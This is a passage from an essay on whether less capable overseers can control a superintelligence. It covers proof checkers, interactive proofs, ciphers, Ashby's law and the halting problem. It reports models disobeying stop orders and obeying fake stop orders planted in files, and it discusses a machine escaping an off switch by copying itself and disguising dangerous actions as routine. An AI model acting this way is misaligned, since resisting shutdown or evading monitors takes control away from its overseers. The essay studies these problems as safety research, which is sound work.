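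The newer experiment also shows that a machine can be too willing to stop. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's rate of non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23%. They then hid fake orders to stop in files that the models read while working. Fable 5 obeyed 1 of the 32 fake orders, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had disobeyed only 4% of the unsigned orders on the same kind of task, obeyed 26. If a machine stops for anyone who asks, whoever can get a message to it controls it, so its makers also need a way to prove that an order comes from them.

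## Proof checkers and ciphers: how a weak party can bind a strong one

A digital signature is the usual way to prove where an order comes from. Anyone can check one in a fraction of a second, while forging one is meant to take longer than any attacker can wait. Several mathematical methods like this give one side a far easier task than the other, and the less intelligent side can take the easier task. Some of these methods are provably secure against any opponent, however intelligent.

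### Why checking is easier than finding

To find the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, we can try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until we reach 83, the 23rd prime, which divides it evenly. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. The gap between the work of finding the factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. If the two factors are primes with 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but finding them by dividing by one prime after another would take it longer than the universe has existed.

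The check works the same way whoever proposes the answer. If a superintelligence claims that the factors are 81 and 99, a pocket calculator can show that this is wrong, because they multiply to 8,019. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, compares such evidence to a receipt, which is "quick to check but may be endless to find".

### Inside a proof checker

A mathematical proof is also easy to check if it leaves nothing out. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Lean, a program for writing and checking such proofs. Its kernel, the small part that everything else relies on, contains a fixed set of rules for getting from one statement to the next. One rule lets a proof conclude B from A and "if A, then B". So from "12 is divisible by 4" and "if a number is divisible by 4, it is even", a proof may conclude that 12 is even. If a proof instead goes from "14 is even"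 to "14 is divisible by 4", no rule allows the step, and the kernel rejects the proof, however reputable or persuasive its author is.

Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a set of university course notes, describes two ways to keep the trusted part of such a program small. In the first, only a few trusted functions can create a theorem, so the rest of the program has to call them. In the second, which Lean broadly follows, the program writes out the whole proof as a certificate and a separate checker verifies it. People can then run several checkers, written by different programmers, on the same certificate.

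Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again. He considers it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past the checker.

Less than eight months later, on July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Kumar had produced it with help from AI. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited an error in how the kernel handled one unusual kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan used the same error to prove a plain contradiction, from which any statement follows. The developers released a fix an hour after his report.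 A second checker, nanoda, did not have this error, but according to Lean (2026) it had a different one, and Kumar showed how a single false proof could exploit both.

A superintelligence would presumably find such errors sooner than people do, so relying on a new or complicated checker is risky. But once a kernel has no errors left and its axioms are consistent, no prover, however intelligent, can get it to accept a false theorem. Its programmers have to get a fairly small piece of code right, which is a much smaller task than matching the intelligence of every mind that might attack it.

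### Proofs too long for people to check

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. The model GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to put it into Lean and check it.

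While working on the problem, the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 700 years to read without a break. Nobody has to read them, because the validity of the Lean proof does not depend on how the agents found it. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

Late in 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days. Mathematicians spent two months checking Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof before they found a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair. Claude's proof has 13 million lines, and the proof checker Lean checked them all. People still needed to know whether Claude had proved the right theorem, so a separate program compared the theorem as stated in Claude's proof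 with the version in Lean's main public library.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same approach to software. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs, which feed inputs to the libraries. The proofs show that each program will finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of the more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. If the proofs are sound and the real computer behaves like the mathematical model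 of it, even a superintelligence could not crash one of these programs with an input under that limit.

A laboratory could use a checker to restrict a superintelligence much more severely. Suppose the machine's only output goes to a correct checker, and people see only a lamp, which lights up at noon if the machine has proved the statement they chose that morning. The machine can withhold a proof, but it cannot light the lamp for a false statement or send people any other message. The lamp would still be useful to people who wanted to know whether a bridge design or a piece of software met a precise requirement. The arrangement works only if the machine cannot affect the world in any other way, and the checker does not ensure that.

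### Questioning an all-powerful prover

Some true claims have no known short proof. For example, proving that White can force a win in a long game might require listing an answer to every possible defense, and the list could be too long to write down. In the 1980s computer scientists found that a verifier can sometimes do without such a list if she can ask questions and toss coins. In an interactive proof, a verifier with an ordinary computer questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power.

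Suppose a color-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin, and swaps the balls only if it lands heads. She then shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colors differ, he can always answer correctly. If the balls are identical, he sees the same thing either way, so he can only guess, and he will be right half the time.

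One correct answer proves little. But if she repeats the test n times with a new coin toss each time, a liar gets through every round with probability

(1/2)ⁿ

A liar's chance of guessing correctly every time is 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds, about 1 in a million after 20 and about 1 in a trillion after 40. These odds are the same for a superintelligence, as long as it cannot see or predict the coin and has no other way to tell the balls apart, such as a scratch on one of them.

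The same method works for mathematical claims that the verifier could not easily check herself. Suppose the prover claims two networks of 20 points are different, meaning that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabelings, too many to try by hand. Instead, the verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one she picked. If the networks are different, an all-powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, and the prover again has to guess.

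In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that two sets of questions, IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). IP contains the questions on which a verifier with limited time can use this kind of questioning to check an all-powerful prover's answers, with only a small chance of accepting a false one. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with limited memory, however long it took. "Limited" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

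For example, the question of who can force a win in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board, is in PSPACE for boards of every size. A computer could try every line of play and reuse its memory for each, though on a large board this would take far too long. By Shamir's theorem, a player who could never work out the winner herself can still check the answer by questioning an opponent she doesn't trust. This partly answers the difficulty with starting positions in chess, where the weaker side needs to know that its position is winning. (Proposals to have AI models debate in front of a human judge draw on the same theory.) But this kind of checking works only for questions with exact rules, like those of Hex, and nobody could write down such rules for everything a superintelligence might do to its guards.

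### A cipher that no mind can break

Most encryption on the internet relies on problems that seem to take too long to solve, such as factoring a very large number. A superintelligence might find a faster way to solve them. The one-time pad, an older and simpler cipher, has no such weakness.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the message STOP. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and draws a random number from 0 to 25 for each letter of the message. These numbers are the key, and Bob already has a copy. Alice adds the key to the message and subtracts 26 from any total of 26 or more:

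| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | S = 18 | T = 19 | O = 14 | P = 15 |
| Key | 7 | 2 | 23 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 21 | 37 − 26 = 11 | 26 − 26 = 0 |
| Letter sent | Z | V | L | A |

Bob subtracts the key from ZVLA and gets STOP. A superintelligence that intercepts ZVLA could try all 26⁴ = 456,976 possible keys. The key 7, 2, 23, 11 produces STOP, but 3, 21, 3, 7 produces WAIT, and 11, 6, 7, 13 produces OPEN. Every four-letter text results from exactly one key, and Alice was equally likely to draw any key.

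Let m be a possible message and c the letters sent. The chance of sending c is the same for every message, P(c | m) = 1/26⁴, so by Bayes' theorem

P(m | c) = P(m)

Seeing ZVLA should not change how likely the machine thinks STOP is. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s. Faster or better thinking would not help, because the letters contain no information about the message except its length.

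Alice has therefore limited what any mind can do, including a superintelligence. The limit seems to meet Rudnick's conditions for significant control. The machine could have read an ordinary message, and only Alice's encryption stops it from reading this one. If she and Bob destroy the key, the limit will last as long as the machine does. Alice doesn't have to be as intelligent as the machine, so the capability premise is false as Rudnick states it, even after his revision. He could reply that this limit is trivial, since the machine can still do almost anything else. That is true, and encrypting one message is nowhere near solving the control problem. But to defend his argument this way, he would need a new premise about limits that matter, and a reason to think that only an equal could impose them.

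The guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. During the Second World War, Soviet officials issued some pages of key twice, which later let American codebreakers read parts of the messages encrypted with them. A machine could also steal the key, guess the message from what it knows about Alice, or persuade Bob to reveal it.

The pad also doesn't prove who sent an order. If the machine guesses that ZVLA means STOP, it can replace the letters with DCFE, which Bob's key will turn into WAIT. Alice and Bob can prevent this by agreeing in advance on a separate random 20-letter code word for each order. A machine that intercepts the code word for STOP learns nothing about the one for WAIT, and has about a 1 in 2 × 10²⁸ chance of guessing it. The machine might still be able to block Alice's message.

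### Proving the right thing

A different weakness of proof checkers is that they cannot check whether a theorem is the one people needed. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. She should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

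Experts make mistakes like this too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI systems to audit CLEVER, a collection of 161 programming problems for testing whether AI can write verified code, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the problems. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that AI has made proofs easier to produce, so the hard part is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They discuss an Anthropic manager who had a model translate some software into Lean, which led to 16 bug fixes. They consider the bugs real and the result good news, but point out that it doesn't establish whether the software is correct.

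A proof also assumes that everything the program runs on works. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a verified file-compression program. The test revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run.

These problems are much worse for harm in the physical world. To prove that a machine will never poison anyone, its makers would need a definition of poisoning and a mathematical model of human bodies, of chemistry and of everything the machine might release. If they define harm as injury, illness or death, the definition may well allow Rudnick's example of a gas that leaves people able to feel only happiness. A superintelligence would be better than its makers at finding such omissions. Some useful properties are easier to define, such as a program never sending data over a network or a switch cutting the power.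 Proofs of those properties could form part of a box, but they would not show that the whole box is secure.

### When the filter is weaker than the model

Cryptography can also help the stronger side. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models, no filter on incoming requests can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

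This is probably the closest thing to a mathematical proof of the capability premise, since the filter fails because it has less computing power than the model. But the theorem proves only that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They also require the filter to let innocent requests through, whereas a filter that blocks every request is safe and takes no intelligence to run. They conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, which its makers have.

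Filtering is harder than proof checking because the filter has to find something that someone has hidden. Whoever submits a proof wants the checker to be able to follow it, because the checker will otherwise reject it.

Ball and colleagues use their results to criticize a 2025 proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others to build a "Scientist AI", which explains the world without pursuing goals of its own, and use it to guard more dangerous systems. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that such a guard must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted system at all. This is a strong objection to guards that have to judge for themselves whether an action is harmful, but a guard that only checks proofs can be far simpler than the machine that writes them.

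### Provably safe AI

Several researchers want to make proofs the main way of controlling advanced AI. In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should write programs along with proofs that the programs are safe, and that hardware should run only programs with such proofs. In 2024 a larger group, including Bengio, proposed that a safe system should have a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against both. Of these three parts, the verifier has advanced the most since then. The proofs for the 123 libraries relied on a model of a computer, which is far easier to write than a model of the world.

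Critics also argue from the limits of computation. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. Only a machine whose behavior has stopped changing could stay certified as safe. He also argues that a second AI could not do the checking, because any AI able to audit a general one would have to be general too, and would need its own auditor. Melo and colleagues (2025) had argued that designers can avoid such problems by building only finite machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this lets designers check a particular machine, but not whatever it later turns itself into.

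Gumbau Mezquita's argument is about a verifier that has to reach the right verdict on every machine. Makers could demand less by letting a machine install a new version of itself only if it supplies a proof that the new version meets the specification. The proof checker would not have to predict anything or be an AI. Gumbau Mezquita regards such schemes as a sacrifice, because the machine would have to give up safe improvements that it can't prove safe.

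Pérez-Acle proves that any checkable set of rules that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe ones. But Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can still guarantee to approve every program on a suitable narrower list and no forbidden ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficult cases were rare and came mainly from programs designed to cause trouble. A superintelligence could write any number of such programs, but the gatekeeper would not run them without a valid proof.

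## The law of requisite variety: must a regulator match what it regulates?

Dyson states Ashby's Law as the claim that a controller must be as complex as what it controls. Ashby proved something weaker, and his result depends on a condition that people who cite the law often leave out. If Dyson's version were a theorem, and if more intelligent systems were also more complex, it would strongly support the capability premise. But a gatekeeper that runs only programs with valid proofs seems to violate Dyson's version, because it can only run or refuse a program, while a superintelligence could write any number of programs.

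### Ashby's game

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, describes regulation as a game between two players. D, the source of disturbances, moves first by choosing a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees this and chooses a column. The cell where the row and column meet is the outcome. R tries to keep the outcome constant, or within an acceptable range, whatever D does.

Suppose the plants in a greenhouse will die if the temperature falls below 20 degrees. The gardener has one vent, which lowers the temperature by 4 degrees when open. With the vent closed, the temperature ranges from 20 to 27 degrees, depending on the weather.

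| Weather | Vent closed | Vent open | Gardener's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 21 | 17 | 21 |
| 3 | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| 4 | 23 | 19 | 23 |
| 5 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 25 | 21 | 21 |
| 7 | 26 | 22 | 22 |
| 8 | 27 | 23 | 23 |

With eight kinds of weather and two responses, the gardener ends up with four possible temperatures, and no rule for using the vent could leave fewer. Each temperature appears at most once in each column, so it can result from at most two kinds of weather. Eight kinds of weather therefore need at least 8/2 = 4 temperatures. In general, such a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c outcomes.

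Ashby called the number of distinguishable states or moves variety, and usually measured it in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2. Division then becomes subtraction. If V(D), V(R) and V(O) are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, the law of requisite variety is

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

For the greenhouse, 3 bits minus 1 bit leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. A vent with four positions, lowering the temperature by 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees, would leave two outcomes. With eight positions, one for each kind of weather, the gardener could keep the greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees.

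Ashby pointed out that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is about how people can arrange entries in a table. It therefore holds in every possible world, as Rudnick's premises must.

Even so, the law doesn't support the capability premise. The gardener has 1 bit of variety against the weather's 3 and still halves the number of outcomes. The law rules out only complete control by a regulator with too little variety, whereas Rudnick has to rule out even a partial limit on the outcome. Partial control may also be all the gardener wants, if the plants do equally well at 20 and 23 degrees.

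### Cutting the power

The proof of the law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, which means that if R always makes the same response, different disturbances must lead to different outcomes. Ashby added this condition to exclude tables that make R's game too easy to be interesting. But people who have to control a superintelligence would benefit from the easier games he excluded.

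Suppose a machine can take any of eight actions, each with a different result, and its operator can leave the power on or cut it. If she cuts it, all eight actions end with the machine stopped. The "power off" column contains the same outcome eight times, so the condition fails. The operator has 1 bit of variety against the machine's 3, yet she can reduce eight outcomes to one. She could do the same if the machine had a billion possible actions, without knowing which one it had taken.

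Ashby derived a weaker bound for tables like this. If no outcome appears more than k times in a column, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R)

Here k is 8, so the bound is 3 − 3 − 1 = −1 bits. Variety cannot be negative, so the law no longer rules anything out.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry by Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn in Principia Cybernetica Web, calls this kind of reduction "buffering". It notes that people often cite a stronger law, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, and that this stronger law is not true in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in quite a complex environment. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still states the stronger law as a theorem for designers of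 AI agents, without Ashby's condition.

Ashby contrasted two kinds of defense. A tortoise's shell reduces many different bites and blows to almost nothing without detecting any of them. A fencer without armor has to watch his opponent and parry each thrust. The law is an obstacle for anyone who tries to control a machine in the fencer's way. One of Ashby's exercises is about a general who faces ten divisions, each able to maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signalers each send him 60 letters a minute for 8 hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, about 6% of the 10 million he would need to counter every maneuver. A more brilliant general would have the same problem, because the limit is how much the signalers can send. A wide river between the armies would help him more, because it would block many maneuvers without his having to detect them,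 as the shell does with blows.

An off switch works like a shell only if none of the machine's actions makes a difference after the power goes off. If one of its eight actions is to copy itself to a computer elsewhere, cutting the power leaves two possible outcomes, because the machine may have stopped or may still be running there. A superintelligence might find many actions like that, and each one that leads to a different outcome makes the switch less useful. This is a strong reason to doubt off switches, but it is a claim about what the table contains, and Ashby's law applies only once the table is given. Rudnick would have to show that no possible world contains both a superintelligence and a switch it cannot get around.

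### Must a good regulator be a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to go further than the law of requisite variety. If its title were literally true, people could control a superintelligence only by having a model of it, and an accurate model would presumably not fit in a human head. Harwood (2024), in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, says that the paper has been cited more than 1,700 times but that people dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

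Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is 0 if the outcome is always the same, and it is highest when all the outcomes are equally likely. An optimal regulator is one that makes the entropy as low as the situation allows.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to a given state of the system with one action and sometimes with another, and the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by using the action with the more common outcome more often, so it was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all the actions it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It could just as well pick one of them and always use that. The simplest optimal regulator therefore follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state:

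h: S → R

Conant and Ashby called a regulator a model of the system if it has a rule that assigns a response to each of the system's states. The rule can assign the same response to many states, so it may leave out nearly everything about them. The rule "Open the vent if the greenhouse would otherwise reach 24 degrees" is a model of the weather in this sense, although it distinguishes only two kinds of day and contains nothing about clouds or wind.

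An operator who cuts the power whatever state the machine is in also has such a rule. The outcome never varies, so its entropy is 0. She is therefore an optimal regulator of the machine, though all its states are the same in her "model". Conant and Ashby also accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, but considered those regulators unnecessarily complex.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. A regulator can follow a good rule without reconstructing the system's state internally. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he describes a situation in which a regulator does need a model. It has to store its observations in a limited memory before it finds out which of many goals it will have to pursue.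 If the possible goals are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows the best performance must keep all the relevant information about the system's state. Similarly, a student who doesn't know which question will be on an exam has to learn the subject instead of memorizing one answer.

People with one fixed aim for a superintelligence, such as keeping every message inside a sealed room, are like the student who knows the question. If they instead want the machine to do whatever they happen to want next year, they are like the student who doesn't, and Wentworth's theorem gives them a reason to expect that they, or the devices they rely on, will need a good model. That makes the control problem harder to solve in full, but it doesn't rule out imposing a limit.

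Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proves a version that needs fewer assumptions about the system. He treats the world, W, and the regulator, R, as computer programs that exchange signals. The complexity of the world's output is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A good regulator makes the output simpler than it would have been without one, and Δ is the number of bits by which it does so. M(W:R) is the number of bits that knowing the regulator saves when describing the world. For any particular pair of programs, Ruffini shows that

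P(W, R | output) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) − Δ)

where C is a constant. For each bit by which M(W:R) falls short of Δ, the bound on the pair's probability halves. A regulator that greatly simplifies the output therefore probably shares a lot of information with the world it regulates.

"Probably" here refers to the probability Ruffini assigns each program before anyone observes the output, which halves with every extra bit of length. Suppose a machine would print a text of 1,000 bits, and a switch makes it print a blank page of 10 bits instead, so that Δ is 990. If it takes 20 bits to describe the switch, the switch can share only about 20 bits with the machine, and the bound is roughly C × 2⁻⁹⁷⁰. The combination is extremely improbable by this measure, yet people could easily build it. The theorem concerns what an observer should infer on seeing a blank page, which many simpler programs could also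 have produced. It doesn't restrict people who already have the complicated machine and attach a switch to it.

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model of its environment. This model can be trivial, which explains how many simple artificial creatures manage without any apparent model. If a trivial model is enough, needing a model does not prevent humans from controlling a more intelligent system.

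### From variety to intelligence

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot model superintelligent systems, and that Ashby showed such modeling to be necessary for successful control. The first claim is plausible if modeling a system means being able to predict in detail what it will do. But the theorem requires only a rule for responding, which people can have without being able to make such predictions, so the argument depends on using "model" in two different senses.

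Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligence would face nearly infinite possibilities, so it would need to create new knowledge of all kinds to have enough variety to stay safe. In his view, nobody could limit what it creates without taking away the variety it needs. This is a good objection to a plan that requires a correct response to every situation, but a weaker one to plans that make many situations end in the same way. Yampolskiy himself quotes a result by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd that is compatible with such plans. They showed that each bit of information a controller gathers lets it reduce a system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without information. A controller can cut the power without knowing what the machine is doing, and this may reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero.

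Variety also differs from intelligence. A die has six possible results but no intelligence. A chess master may have less variety than a beginner in a given position, because the master considers only two or three moves worth playing, while the beginner might play any of 30. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence depends on how well an agent performs, not on how many moves it has.

Ashby suggested that what people call intellectual power might be the power of appropriate selection. Picking the right card from a pack of 52 is a selection of log₂ 52 ≈ 5.7 bits, and solving a puzzle means selecting the right answer from all possible ones. Regulating as a fencer does also means repeatedly selecting the right response. A defender of the capability premise could therefore argue that the less intelligent party will always do too little selection to control the more intelligent one.

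But D's variety, in Ashby's law, is the number of rows in the table, however skillfully D chooses among them. If every row contains an acceptable outcome and R knows where it is, R will succeed whether a superintelligence or the roll of a die picks the row. D's intelligence matters because people may not know the whole table. Both of Ashby's players can see it, but if Yudkowsky is right about rich domains, the guards of a superintelligence could not. That danger is serious, but it comes from people's ignorance of the table, and Ashby's law does not make it greater.

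### Amplifying one side and reducing the other

Ashby's own conclusion was nearly the opposite of the capability premise. He argued that a regulator can build another regulator with more capacity than its own. Suppose a water bath needs correcting up or down 100 times a day to stay at a fixed temperature. Over a year, that takes 36,500 one-bit choices. If designing and building a thermostat takes choices worth 1,000 bits, the thermostat multiplies its maker's capacity to regulate about 36 times. Similarly, twenty mechanics could keep 2,000 rooms at the right temperature by maintaining air conditioners, even if they could never adjust all the rooms by hand. Ashby also gave the example of genes, which build a brain that grows into something better than they could have specified in detail.

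The extra capacity has to come from outside the person, just as a crane driver lifts a heavy load with the engine's power and not his own. The thermostat gets its information directly from the water. This is easy to arrange because a thermostat has no aims that could conflict with its maker's. If controlling a superintelligence required an amplifier of similar intelligence, people would have to control the amplifier too.

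The same idea appears in a paper that seems at first to support Rudnick. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, discuss how companies can supervise AI agents and conclude that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Their reason is that the variety of the agents' behavior grows very quickly while a person's capacity stays the same. Ten agents with eight possible actions each, for example, have 8¹⁰ combinations of actions, or more than a billion. Telukunta and his co-authors express the requirement for oversight as

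H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behavior, H(O) is the variety of the overseers' responses, and H(A | O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains once we know what the overseers did. The inequality H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O) holds for any two variables, because one variable can't carry more information about another than it contains. Since every overseer satisfies it, it can't show that oversight fails. Even an overseer who is asleep satisfies it. Her response never changes, so H(O) is 0, and it reveals nothing about the agents, so H(A | O) equals H(A) and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.

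Their next inequality is more useful:

V(human) × G ≥ V(agents)

G is the gain from tools such as automatic sorting, summaries and rules for passing on only the unusual cases. If a team can judge 200 actions a day and its agents take 100,000, the team needs a gain of 500. A filter that handles 99.8% of the actions and passes on the rest would provide that gain. So Telukunta and colleagues argue that overseers need help, not that oversight is impossible. Their inequality doesn't account for whether the filter passes on the right 200 actions. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would try to make its most dangerous actions look routine.

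People can also reduce the variety on the machine's side. Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. A heating system might be able to produce much more heat than its owner ever lets it. The law depends on effective variety. If a superintelligence could do a trillion things but would only ever do ten of them, its overseers would have to deal with only those ten. Motivation selection aims to limit what the machine would do in this way, and neither the law of requisite variety nor the good regulator theorem rules it out. It is hard to know which ten, though, because a record of what the machine has done so far doesn't show everything it would be willing to do.

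Such limits also have a drawback, according to Chin and colleagues, because enforcing alignment usually lowers a system's effective variety and leaves it less able to deal with surprises. A delivery company that allows its drivers no discretion makes them easier to manage, but they may not be able to find another route when snow closes the road. The makers of a superintelligence would face the same choice on a larger scale, because they would presumably want it to find solutions they could not have listed in advance.

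## The halting problem and the order "Disobey!"

If nobody can list in advance everything a machine will do, its makers might want to check its program for harmful behavior before they run it. No method of checking can work for every program, and several authors have concluded from this that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence.

### Programs that never stop

A program that counts down from ten to zero eventually stops, and a program that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. Other programs are harder to judge. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Pérez-Acle, who uses this example, notes that nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. But in November 2026 the conjecture was still unproved, so nobody knew whether the program would stop.

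The halting problem is to find a method that works out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there is no such method. Suppose there were one, called H. Someone could then write a program C that applies H to C's own code, runs forever if H predicts that C will stop, and stops if H predicts that C will run forever. H is wrong about C either way, so it does not work for every program.

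Anyone who knows what H predicts about C can easily see what C will do. But if that person also uses a general method, someone can write another program on which that method fails.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used Turing's theorem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, which works out for any program R and any data D whether running R on D will harm people. Now take any program T with an input I, and run it in isolation, so that T itself cannot hurt anyone. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. It follows that

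HaltHarm(T, I) harms people ⇔ T stops on input I

For example, if T searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm is harmless exactly when the conjecture is true. People could find out whether any program stops by putting it into HaltHarm and applying the harm checker. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect harm checker.

The step from harm to containment depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and "allows it otherwise". An operator who never switches the machine on prevents all harm but does not contain it in this sense, because she also prevents all harmless actions. In Rudnick's weak sense of control, she has limited it as much as anyone could. The proof rules out a perfect way to separate harmful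 from harmless behavior, but people can prevent harm without one.

The proof depends little on superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program that any computer can run, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Apart from its limited memory, a laptop meets the first condition too. So does a person, according to Turing's remark, which they quote, that a man with paper, pencil and eraser who follows strict instructions is in effect a universal computer. By the same proof, no method can work out for every possible set of instructions whether a clerk who follows them will eventually do harm, but employers can still limit what their clerks do.

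Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety, and that they are confident for all practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that people could be as confident about a superintelligence. The doubt is reasonable, but they concede that computability theory cannot settle it.

Their claim also became more careful. An early version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), calls containment impossible, while the 2021 version calls "total containment" impossible and allows for a checker with an arbitrarily small error rate. Approving a harmful program could be catastrophic, which is far worse than losing the use of a harmless one. The theorem allows a checker that never approves a harmful program, as long as it refuses some harmless ones.

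Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such checking can be in practice. These are simple programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before they stop. In 2021 the record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 symbols, after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 volunteers completed a computer-checked proof that confirmed the record. People can therefore settle hard cases one size at a time, but no single method can settle every size. A superintelligence would be vastly larger than a five-state program, and Alfonseca and colleagues reasonably expect it to be harder to check. But size alone does not make a program hard to check, since a million copies of the countdown from ten, run one after another, will certainly stop.

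Another option is to run the program and block harmful actions when it attempts them. In the proof, harm is a single explicit operation, so a monitor could wait for it. Real harm is harder to recognize. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), if a system is sufficiently expressive, no general method can decide whether an action will cause harm, even at runtime. Sending a file, for example, might be harmful only if a program inside it eventually does something on somebody else's computer. A monitor could avoid this problem by blocking all files. The same paper also includes the caveat that such results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

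### Which rules a gatekeeper can check

Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper can establish about programs that an AI assistant submits. The gatekeeper may read a program's code and run it for as long as necessary, but needs finite evidence, which a machine can check, for every verdict. The answer depends on the rule:

| Rule for the program | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
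|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives | No | No |
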